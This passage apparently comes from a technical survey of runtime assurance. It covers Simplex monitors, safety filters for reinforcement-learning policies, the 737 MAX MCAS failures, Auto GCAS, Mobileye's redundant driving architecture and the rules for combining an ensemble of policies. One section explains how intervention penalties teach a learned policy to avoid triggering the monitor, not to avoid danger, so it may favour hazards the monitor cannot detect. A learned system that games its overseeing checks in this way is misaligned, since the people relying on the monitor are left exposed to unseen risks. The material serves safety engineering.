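| How far ahead the monitor looked (s) | Largest deviation with one backup (m) | Largest deviation with two backups (m) |
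|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.44 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The setting that kept the simulated robot within a metre of its path let the real robot stray by more than eleven metres. The model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot needed more time to recover than the calculation allowed. Looking further ahead compensated for this, but the researchers had to find the right interval by experiment, and no proof covers it. The second backup did not help at 0.5 seconds. The violations occurred when the system switched directly to the faster backup during a recovery.

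The tests support the claim about speed. Over nearly 82,000 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. Before they promise real-time performance, the researchers want to investigate why the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average. The monitor also supervised a primary controller that had learned from human driving. With a lookahead of 0.6 seconds, it kept the robot within 0.41 metres of its path over three runs on an urban track.

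### When the override is wrong

All these filters rely on measurements of the system's state. Suppose the robot's distance sensor sticks at 0.01 units although the wall is far away. The correcting filter lets the robot creep forward at a speed of about 0.01. The exponential blend gives the backup 99 per cent of the weight and drives the robot backwards for as long as the fault lasts. After five units of time, the robot is 12 units further back and still accelerating, which is dangerous if something is behind it. A latched backup would also keep driving the robot backwards if its release condition depended on the faulty sensor.

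A single faulty sensor had a similar effect on each of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. It moved the horizontal stabiliser while the pilots' control columns moved the elevators behind it, so their effects added together without MCAS filtering the pilots' commands. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

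The Lion Air aircraft, the first to crash, had an improperly calibrated replacement sensor, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Its reading was off by 21 degrees. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019) reports that the same fault had activated MCAS on a flight the day before. That crew did not understand what was happening either, because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit seems to have been crucial in helping them.

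On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the left sensor's reading became wrong ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how the crew found it increasingly hard, and eventually impossible, to oppose MCAS with the control columns and the electric trim switches.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), begins its list of safety issues with MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a reset that let MCAS repeat its commands, and the extent of MCAS's authority over the stabiliser. These faults made one another worse. A wrong reading triggered a nose-down command, and when the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again. Each activation could move the stabiliser significantly, and the movements accumulated. Limiting each command is therefore not enough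 if the component can keep repeating it.

The design of MCAS relied on the crew to correct a malfunction. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The Indonesian investigators concluded that this assumption, combined with the repeated activations, had led Boeing to underestimate the hazard. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Verifying the parts of an override separately does not show how it interacts with the people or programs it overrides.

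Boeing changed all three features. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and is limited to inputs that the pilots can override with the control column. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong but the system cannot determine which, so its only safe response is to do nothing. That works if the aircraft can fly acceptably without MCAS. A robot approaching a wall cannot use the same rule, because it may need its brake most when the wall's position is uncertain.

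### An override that pilots accepted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also overrides pilots, but it has a much better record. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant. In this section's terms, Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with an implicit test and a latched takeover. On the F-16, it pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

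Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A scheme that shared authority between the pilot and the backup could not have relied on the pilot's share of the command, because the pilot was unconscious.

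Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force had 34 crashes in which a pilot flew an F-16 into the ground between 1992 and 2004, before the system was introduced, with 24 deaths, according to the Air Force News Agency's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves leaves out unnecessary activations and crashes that it failed to prevent. Still, each save shows the override acting correctly in real operation, which none of the simulations can show.

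The designers of Auto GCAS set three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Separate hardware and software tests check for such failures. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it notifies them when a recovery begins and ends. By contrast, the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX records that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

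A 1995 study quantified the second requirement. Test pilots dived at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not disturb an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. This limit also helps keep the system in use, since one pilot warned that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary recovery.

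The consequences of a false alarm also differ. An unnecessary pull-up usually takes an aircraft away from the nearest danger and ends when the path is clear. MCAS pushed the nose down shortly after take-off, when the aircraft had little height to lose, and could do so again. Engineers choosing a backup manoeuvre therefore have to consider what it would do if the monitor triggered it by mistake. Even a pull-up can be fatal if the aircraft is upside down, so Auto GCAS also has to guard against faults in the navigation system it uses to determine which way is up.

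Adding protection against mid-air collisions creates a conflict between backups. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that considers both threats and searches for a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft without hitting the ground. It can find better solutions, but costs more and takes longer to develop. A modular system has a separate monitor and backup for each threat, which makes the parts easier to verify. It deals with the most critical threat first, so if the ground and a geofence are both close, it may cross the geofence to avoid the ground.

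## What changes when the supervised controller is learned?

A safety filter corrects a hand-written controller's actions without changing the controller. If the controller is still learning, every correction also becomes part of its training, so the choice of filter affects the policy it learns.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error. At each step the policy receives the state of the system and outputs an action, and a reward function scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. The policy tries many dangerous actions before training is finished, so engineers who train it on real equipment need safeguards from the start.

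Suppose the robot approaching the wall learns to reach its dock as fast as possible, while a filter brakes fully at the edge of the safe set. The fastest safe run is to accelerate up to the edge and then brake. A policy that always commands full acceleration achieves this because the filter does the braking. It earns the highest reward, but it will hit the wall the first time it runs without the filter. If each intervention reduces the reward, training favours a policy that brakes by itself.

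### Agents that depend on their filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a simulated pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to obey speed limits. For docking, the researchers used four filters. Two switched to a backup and two corrected the command, with an explicit safe set in one of each pair and an implicit safe set in the other.

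They also compared two training algorithms. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent actions, while SAC also reuses older experience. They trained ten agents in each setting, each with a different random seed, then tested them with and without the filter. The table shows results for the PPO agents in two-dimensional docking.

| Filter during training | Penalty for interventions | Docked with filter (%) | Docked without filter (%) | Steps over a limit per attempt, without filter |
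|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | no | 85 | 83 | 155 |
| Explicit switching | yes | 88 | 89 | 1 |
| Explicit correction | no | 96 | 23 | 127 |
| Explicit correction | yes | 93 | 80 | 153 |
| Implicit switching | no | 92 | 34 | 148 |
| Implicit switching | yes | 73 | 46 | 148 |
| Implicit correction | no | 96 | 19 | 115 |
| Implicit correction | yes | 95 | 77 | 156 |

Agents trained without a penalty on three of the filters docked in over 90 per cent of attempts with the filter but in at most 34 per cent without it. Agents trained with explicit switching docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they were over a speed limit for about two thirds of an average attempt, so they still depended on it for safety.

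A penalty of 0.001 per intervention nearly eliminated the violations with explicit switching. It also led agents trained with the correcting filters to dock alone much more often, but they kept speeding. They triggered about 200 interventions per attempt, which reduced their reward by 0.2 in total, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Agents trained with penalties but no filter lost at least 0.1 for every step over a limit, a hundred times the penalty for an intervention. The intervention penalty may have been too small, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to future work.

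In three dimensions, penalties worked better. Penalised agents trained with one of three filters docked without it in 89 to 93 per cent of attempts and were over a limit for only one to six steps. The fourth filter, implicit correction, intervened at every step and made docking almost impossible. Even agents trained without it, which docked in 80 per cent of attempts with no filter, docked in only 3 per cent when it was on.

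The most reliable agents overall trained without a filter and were penalized for breaking the limits. In two dimensions they docked with no filter running in 68 to 93 per cent of attempts, with about one step over a limit. The researchers repeated this filter-free training for each filter comparison and the results varied by 25 percentage points, so gaps of up to that size between groups may be due to chance. The largest drops in the table are well above that. But agents can learn this way only where violations do no harm, as in a simulation. For training that has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with an intervention penalty, preferably explicit switching, which acts only at the last moment and leaves the agent more room to explore.

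They also concluded that filters help PPO more than SAC. The evidence is weaker here, because SAC agents rarely docked under any conditions, and the researchers suspect that the rewards suited PPO better. On the easier pendulum task, PPO agents trained with a filter balanced just as well when it was removed, whether or not training had penalized them.

### Learning from rejected actions

When a filter replaces an action, the training algorithm can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the system carried out. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, PPO agents trained on the corrected actions never docked without the filter, even though recording those actions seems a sensible way to show the policy what it should have done. In the two-dimensional task with explicit switching, the filter still overrode the trained agents at practically every step.

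Phan, Grosu and colleagues had found the same on a pendulum with two other algorithms in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). They call an action unrecoverable if the backup could no longer guarantee safety after it. One group of policies learned from the actions the backup substituted for unrecoverable ones. The other group learned from the rejected actions themselves, each recorded with a large penalty, after which the backup ended the run safely. The researchers tested the finished policies from 1,000 starting states. The first group produced an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The second group completed all 500 steps of every test without one.

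A policy trained only on acceptable actions gets no information about where the unacceptable ones begin. The experiment does not fully isolate this explanation, because the second method also ended the run after each rejected action. Learning from corrections can also work. SAC agents learned to balance Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum from corrected actions and balanced it equally well without the filter.

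### Training through a filter that stays on

A policy's dependence on its filter matters less if the filter will never be removed. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to perform as well as possible with its filter. The policy receives only its task reward, and the filter's corrections act as part of the environment. This training doesn't teach the policy to be safe by itself, so the filter has to stay on when the robot is in use.

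The filter is also learned. One network estimates Q, the worst harm that would follow an action even if the best possible avoiding actions came after it. A positive Q predicts a violation. A second network, the filter, learns to change the proposed action a to a new action a′ that minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ max(0, Q(a′) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin and λ is the weight given to safety. If some action is safe, a large λ pushes the filter towards the nearest one. If none is, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm, whereas an ordinary correcting filter would have no solution.

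The researchers tested variants of the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a system like the robot at the wall had to keep its position between −1 and 1, although its reward was highest at −2 and 2. The best possible safe controller scores −219.4 on this task. The second task involved a car.

| Version | Score, position task | Safe runs, position task (%) | Score, car task | Safe runs, car task (%) |
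|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 | 100 | 19.2 | 100 |
| New policy trained through the finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98 | 18.5 | 100 |
| Policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5 | 9.0 | 98.4 |
| No practice runs by the backup | −221.6 | 83.9 | 18.2 | 97.7 |
| A quarter of the safety weight λ | −208.2 | 0.01 | 19.0 | 95.3 |

On the car task, a policy that had not trained through the filter lost more than half its score when the filter corrected it. How much a filter lowers the score therefore depends partly on whether the policy has adapted to it. The last row shows that the safety of a learned filter depends heavily on tuning. With λ too low, almost every run of the position task broke the constraint, and the score went up.

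They also trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk near areas that represented people. With their method, the robot stayed clear of these areas in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 simulated runs and kept 97 per cent of the reward of an unfiltered policy, which stayed clear in only 80 per cent. A conventional filter with a barrier function could match that safety rate, but kept only 90 per cent of the reward. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, their method stayed clear in 85.5 per cent of runs and the best conventional filter in 84.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests on a real humanoid produced no safety statistics.

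The theorem behind the method assumes a perfect filter, which keeps the system safe from every state where that is possible and never changes an action that would have kept it safe anyway. If training finds the best policy under such a filter, that policy achieves as much reward as the best policy that obeys the safety constraint without a filter. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one and has no formal guarantee.

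### When a filter helps the policy learn

Training with a filter can also produce a policy that rarely needs it. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computing and communication but delay corrections. Their filter predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the predicted state crosses a limit, a backup controller takes over and uses the shortest interval.

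Each override deducted 100 points from the policy's reward, when the most it could otherwise gain in a step was 18. Relative to the other rewards, this penalty was far larger than Hamilton and colleagues'. Policies trained with SAC never triggered an override in normal tests. Other policies were trained without the filter or its penalty, using a third algorithm, DQN.

| System | Average interval, trained with filter (s) | Average interval, trained without filter (s) |
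|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 | 0.222 |

This comparison removes the filter and the penalty together, so it cannot show which of them helped. A further test replaced the filter's override with an adjustable penalty on the same condition. On these three systems, the intervals were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than with the filter, and the quadrotor policy violated the condition in up to 35 per cent of cases. In a more complex three-dimensional quadrotor simulation, the adjustable penalty worked as well as the filter, with no violations.

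PPO did badly in this study, with a best average interval on the pendulum of about 0.09 seconds, compared with about 0.4 for DQN. Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so the two studies do not support a general rule about which algorithm to combine with a filter.

The formal guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "hard override" suggests. For a linear approximation of the system, each backup command, held for the shortest interval, does not raise a Lyapunov function if the command is within the motors' limits and a matrix test succeeds. Like other stability guarantees, this does not ensure that every angle stays within its limit. The three-dimensional quadrotor fails the matrix test. Its shortest interval is 0.04 seconds, and the backup is unstable if it holds commands for more than about 0.037 seconds. The policy never triggered the backup in the tests, so the results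 do not show what would happen if it did.

### Returning control to a retrained policy

In the original Simplex architecture, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the primary. If control instead returns automatically to an unchanged policy, the policy may make the same mistake again. In Phan and colleagues' design, the policy therefore keeps learning during a takeover. It continues to propose actions, which the system simulates instead of carrying out, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

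Two rules have been proposed for returning control to the policy. In the first, the monitor simulates the policy for a fixed period and hands control back if no takeover would occur. The second requires the system to be far enough from the states that trigger a takeover. For example, a simulated rover travelling at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second triggers a takeover if its next action would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching between controllers.

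The rover started from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the backup had to take over in 456 of those runs. This provided about 71,000 steps of retraining. In 1,000 tests without the backup, the number in which the policy produced an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because takeovers concentrate the learning on situations the policy handles badly. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the result is weak evidence about retraining for a new environment.

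The policy still failed in 8 of those tests, so the monitor is still necessary. As in any Simplex system, safety depends on the backup and the monitor, so retraining the policy does not affect the guarantee. The guarantee also requires an accurate model for predicting the next step and controllers that know the full state of the system.

Some monitors instead simulate only the untrusted controller, and hand over control when the simulation predicts a collision. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can be too late. In one example, a robot is 1.5 units from a wall and accelerating from speed 2. A simulation of the next half unit of time shows no collision, but the robot already has too little room to stop.

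Miller and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to choose the switching rule itself. They reward use of the untrusted controller and change the reward so that any unsafe rule has a negative total. The safety guarantee holds only if training finds the best rule for a model with finitely many states and that rule's total is not negative.

### Checking a backup that nobody has verified

Some backup controllers are as hard to verify as the policy they protect. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the solution mentioned earlier, in which a monitor checks each backup manoeuvre and stores the latest one that passed. Each plan starts with the primary controller's command, and the backup planner adds the remaining steps. If a plan fails the check or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored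 plan. The primary regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

The system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as it starts with a plan that is safe forever, the monitor accepts only such plans, and the model covers every disturbance that can occur. "Forever" means that the plan's last command can repeat indefinitely without breaking a constraint, as when a car has parked. Miller and colleagues also require that the backup can recover from every safe state, but the proof does not need this condition because it relies on the stored plan, not on the backup's next attempt.

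A second theorem shows that the primary always keeps control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor backup planner therefore reduces performance without endangering the system.

The test used simulated F-16s whose backup controllers were neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When three aircraft flew towards the same point and relied on these networks alone, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin is enough in a simulation that matches the monitor's model exactly, but in real flight a small gust could push two aircraft closer than 1,500 feet.

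Computing time also limits the method. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft choose new commands every two seconds. A late check does not endanger an aircraft, but it leaves the aircraft following an old plan.

### Paired systems in self-driving cars

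A learned driving system can pick up common but wrong habits. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, gives the example of rolling through stop signs. One remedy is to run a simpler, rule-based planner beside the learned one, but if the two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Adding a third system allows a majority vote on yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but a vote may not settle which path to take, because each system may propose a different one.

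Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme deals with the case where the supervised controller is learned. The Primary and the Fallback each produce a path, and the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's path is valid. The scheme arbitrates by following the Primary's path if the Guardian approves it and the Fallback's path otherwise. This rule does not include a check of the Fallback's path. Mobileye defines the three systems by their roles, so the Primary and the Fallback could both be learned.

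Mobileye also states a theorem. If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². The combination fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, so if each fails with probability ε, the exact figure is

3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε = 0.001, this is about three in a million. But if one in ten of the Primary's failures also affects the Guardian, perhaps because fog degrades the sensors of both, the combination fails in at least one in 10,000 cases, over thirty times as often.

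The result therefore depends mainly on whether the systems fail independently. To make this more likely, Mobileye builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. It also relies on independence to reduce testing. If each system misses one critical object in a thousand and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object once in a million, so each system needs to be tested only to the one-in-a-thousand standard. Using different sensors makes shared failures less likely, but doesn't show how rare they are. The selection rule and the theorem are public and easy to check, but Mobileye's account gives no failure rates for the combined system, so readers must trust the company's claim that the failures are independent enough.

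The rule-based part is a separate system called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates safe distances from worst-case assumptions about other road users. Mobileye's goal is for its driving decisions to cause no accidents. A car that follows every rule can still hit a pedestrian its sensors missed, but the goal excludes such perception errors, which Mobileye counts separately.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) discusses the average time between failures as a benchmark for the whole system. According to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of a longer paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three colleagues, a self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers and take no unreasonable risks. The provider discloses where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

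### Hazards outside the constraint

A guarantee covers only the hazards the monitor can detect. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and the safety proof assumes that no obstacle extends more than a centimetre into the gap between neighbouring lines of sight. The obstacles in the simulation were at least half a metre wide. A thin pole could fit into a gap undetected, and the monitor would then approve a path straight into the pole.

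A monitor may also protect against only one of several dangers. In another of their tests, a neural network controlled the insulin dose of a simulated patient with diabetes. Blood sugar is dangerous if it is too low or too high, but the monitor only ensured that it never fell too low. To do this, the backup switched off the insulin pump, which lets blood sugar rise. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' humanoid counts as safe if it stays out of the protected area, even if it falls over.

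Some constraints are hard to put into the form a correcting filter needs. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes a satellite system with 14 constraints, including limits on motion, power and temperature. Most work as barrier functions in a correcting filter, but limits on fuel use do not, so the designers added a switching filter for those.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem with real machines. For a pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the backup would recover. For a rover with a camera and lidar, writing equations to cover every dangerous situation was too difficult, so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles. They also ran the monitor and backup in an isolated part of the same chip, because neural networks can deliver their outputs late and the software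 around them is open to attack. They left methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

Training can make gaps in the monitor's coverage more dangerous. A penalty for interventions teaches a policy to avoid triggering the monitor, which coincides with avoiding danger only where the monitor detects it. If a rover saves time by cutting between two poles that its sensors cannot detect, it receives a higher reward and no penalty whenever it gets through, so training makes that route more likely.

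## When can one unsafe member steer a learned ensemble?

Besides adding a filter, engineers can train several policies, called an ensemble, and combine their outputs in the hope that the sound ones will outweigh a bad one. Whether one unsafe member can steer the ensemble depends on the combination rule and on how likely the other members are to make the same mistake.

### Five speed commands

Suppose five policies each propose a speed for the same robot. Four propose 0.1, and the fifth, which is faulty, proposes 10. The mean is 2.08, about twenty times the speed the other four propose. The median, the middle value when the speeds are sorted, is 0.1, and so is the minimum. If the faulty policy proposes 1,000 instead, the mean rises to about 200, while the median and minimum stay at 0.1.

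With five members, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound commands as long as no more than two members are faulty. The minimum never exceeds a sound command if at least one member is sound. But taking the minimum lets a single member stuck at zero stop the robot, as with DAMN's speed arbiter.

Redundant flight controls pass on the median of several channels that measure or compute the same quantity, a method called mid-value selection. The original MCAS could not do this because it read only one sensor.

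The median protects each number in a command separately. Suppose one sound policy proposes to go straight at speed 5, and another proposes a 40-degree turn at speed 1. A faulty third policy proposes a 40-degree turn at speed 5, which would tip the robot over. The median speed is 5 and the median turn is 40 degrees, so the robot carries out the faulty command exactly.

Voting between discrete actions has a similar weakness if the action with the most votes wins. If three sound members split their votes between turning left, turning right and braking, two faulty members that both vote to accelerate will win.

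### Same training, same mistakes

Both the median and the majority vote rely on faults being rare and independent. As with Mobileye's paired systems, shared failures can remove most of the benefit. If all five members have the same gap in their training data, the median passes on their shared error, and their agreement makes the output look reliable.

A worn part or a loose wire usually affects one channel of a flight control system. Learned policies often share training data, a reward function or the model they started from, so a situation missing from training can mislead all of them.

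Policies trained separately on the same task can behave very differently. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight policies on one task from different random starting points. On new states, they chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Members of an ensemble can therefore disagree about ordinary situations, but they can still all fail in the same situation.

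### Mixing probabilities

Many learned policies output a probability for each action instead of one command. Suppose five policies with equal weights choose between a safe action and an unsafe one. Four give the unsafe action a probability of 0.001, and the faulty fifth gives it 0.5. A linear mixture adds the weighted probabilities:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.10.

This has the same effect as picking one of the five at random and following it. A geometric mixture raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

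unsafe: 0.5^0.2 × 0.001^0.8 ≈ 0.0035

safe: 0.5^0.2 × 0.999^0.8 ≈ 0.87

After rescaling so that the probabilities of the two actions sum to 1, the unsafe action has a probability of about 0.4 per cent. Because the members' probabilities are multiplied, a low probability from one member partly vetoes an action, and a probability of zero vetoes it completely. The faulty member can also veto the safe action this way. The table shows what happens as the faulty member becomes more certain.

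| Rule | Faulty member gives the unsafe action 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mixture | 0.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| Minimum for each action, rescaled | 0.2% | 50% | 100% |
| Median for each action, rescaled | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the faulty member gives the safe action a probability of zero. Under the geometric and minimum rules, this leaves only the unsafe action, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. If the sound members had also given the unsafe action zero, no action would be left. A designer can limit this effect by keeping every member's probabilities at or above 0.001, which brings the unsafe action's probability under the geometric rule back to 1.6 per cent.

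In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine robot policies in a way that corresponds to multiplying their probabilities. Each policy starts from a random motion and refines it in steps, using a network that estimates which changes would make the motion more probable. At every step, the method takes a weighted average of two policies' estimates, which steers the robot towards motions that are probable under both policies. In simulations and on real robots, the combination could outperform both original policies.

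Their explanation is that the errors can cancel. If one estimate is 0.3 too high and the other 0.1 too low, giving the first a quarter of the weight removes the error. But if both are too high, no weighted average is more accurate than the better estimate, except by reducing random noise. Policies with the same gap in their training are more likely to err in the same direction. The best weight also varies by task. Cao and colleagues find it by trying eleven weights and measuring how often the robot succeeds, so the search protects safety only if unsafe runs count as failures.

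Multiplying the policies' probabilities can also bring back the collision with the post. Suppose one policy's probabilities form a bell curve centred 30 degrees to the left, and another's form an equally wide curve centred 30 degrees to the right. Their product has a single peak straight ahead, however narrow the curves are, whereas DAMN's summed votes can keep both peaks. The product avoids the post if each policy gives a high probability to both ways round it and a low probability to the middle.

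### Members that wait for each other

Reinforcement learning often estimates the future reward of each action as a Q-value, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) give each member one part of the reward. Each member reports a Q-value for every action, and an arbiter picks the action with the highest sum.

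How well the combination works depends on what the members assume about later steps. If they learn with Sarsa, an algorithm that evaluates the actions the whole system actually takes, the combination reaches the best overall policy. With Q-learning, a common alternative, each member assumes that the system will follow that member's preferences from the next step onwards, and the combined behaviour is worse than it could be.

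*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this optimism can stop a system completely. Suppose two members each want a different goal worth 1, both goals are one step away, and reaching either one ends the run. With γ = 0.9, each member values waiting at 0.9 because it expects to collect its reward on the next step. Summed over both members, waiting scores 1.8 and going to either goal scores 1, so the system waits forever. Neither member is faulty, and breaking ties at random would not help because waiting always scores higher.

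The researchers tested this in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 75 places for fruit and two ghosts that move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. The ensemble had one member for each possible fruit. With γ = 0.9 and optimistic members, the player went to the centre of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghosts perfectly but collected little fruit, much as a robot can get stuck when its safety filter blocks its progress.

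Lowering γ makes waiting less attractive. If every move can be undone and no reward is negative, the system cannot stall when γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For a player with four moves, that limit is one third. In the game, γ = 0.4 was low enough for near-optimal play. But at that setting, a fruit ten steps away is worth only about 0.0001, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9, so a little noise in the rewards hides it.

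In Laroche and colleagues' own method, each member predicts what the combined system will do next. This method also played almost optimally, and it did better than the low-γ version even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance. However, it is proven to converge to the best policy only if every member sees the full state, and a major reason for dividing a task is to let each member ignore most of that state. A third method, in which members expect random future moves, cannot stall in this way, but it is too cautious near danger and rarely collected all the fruit.

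### Members with louder numbers

Adding Q-values also gives more influence to a member whose rewards happen to be larger. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. They multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written that module. This changed neither the module's preferences nor the danger, but the rabbit's performance settled at a lower level. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for deep-network modules.

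No combination rule removes this problem without giving up something else. Simpkins and Isbell summarise a 2006 result by Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas, which applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections to modules that vote on actions. With three or more actions, no rule can do all of the following:

- work for any set of modules
- choose an action that every module prefers
- rank two actions without regard to a third
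- ignore the scale of each module's values
- prevent any one module from always getting its way.

Simpkins and Isbell drop the last requirement. They train an arbiter that learns which module should decide in each state without comparing the modules' values. With this arbiter, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten did not affect performance.

However, the arbiter needs its own reward, which determines how safe the rabbit is. In the experiment, an uneventful step earned 0.5, a meal earned 1 and meeting the wolf earned 0. A meal therefore gains as much as a death loses, so two extra meals outweigh a death. In a safety-critical system, the designer would want one module to be a dictator, at least over actions that break a constraint.

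### Votes or averages?

An ensemble can also consist of members that all learned the whole task. Laroche and colleagues report that Marco Wiering and Hado van Hasselt combined five learning algorithms in 2008, and that some of the combinations generally did better than any single algorithm. Majority voting and multiplying the algorithms' action probabilities were the two that clearly did better. In *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, majority voting among neural networks did better on a benchmark task than averaging the networks' Q-values.

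Voting can be safer than averaging when one member is badly wrong. Suppose four networks estimate that braking is better than accelerating by 1, and a fifth wrongly estimates that accelerating is better by 10. The average favours accelerating, but the vote is four to one for braking. Voting can fail when a minority is right. If three networks rate driving on slightly higher and two predict a crash that would cost 100, the average favours braking, but the vote favours driving on. Voting is therefore preferable when wild estimates are expected, but if only a few members are expected to detect a hazard, those members should have a veto.

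An arbiter can also follow the most confident member, but a confident member can still choose a bad action. Liu turned the recorded behaviour of eight policies into rules and had an arbiter follow the rule with the highest confidence. On Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing upwards, this did worse than choosing among the rules at random. The rules came from training, when the policies still sampled actions at random, but in the test the policies always took their most probable action. After the rules were rebuilt to match the test, choosing by confidence did better than choosing at random. Even on a pole-balancing task where the method seemed to work, it scored 294 points less than the best single policy, out of a maximum of 500. A comparison method based on Q-values failed on both tasks.

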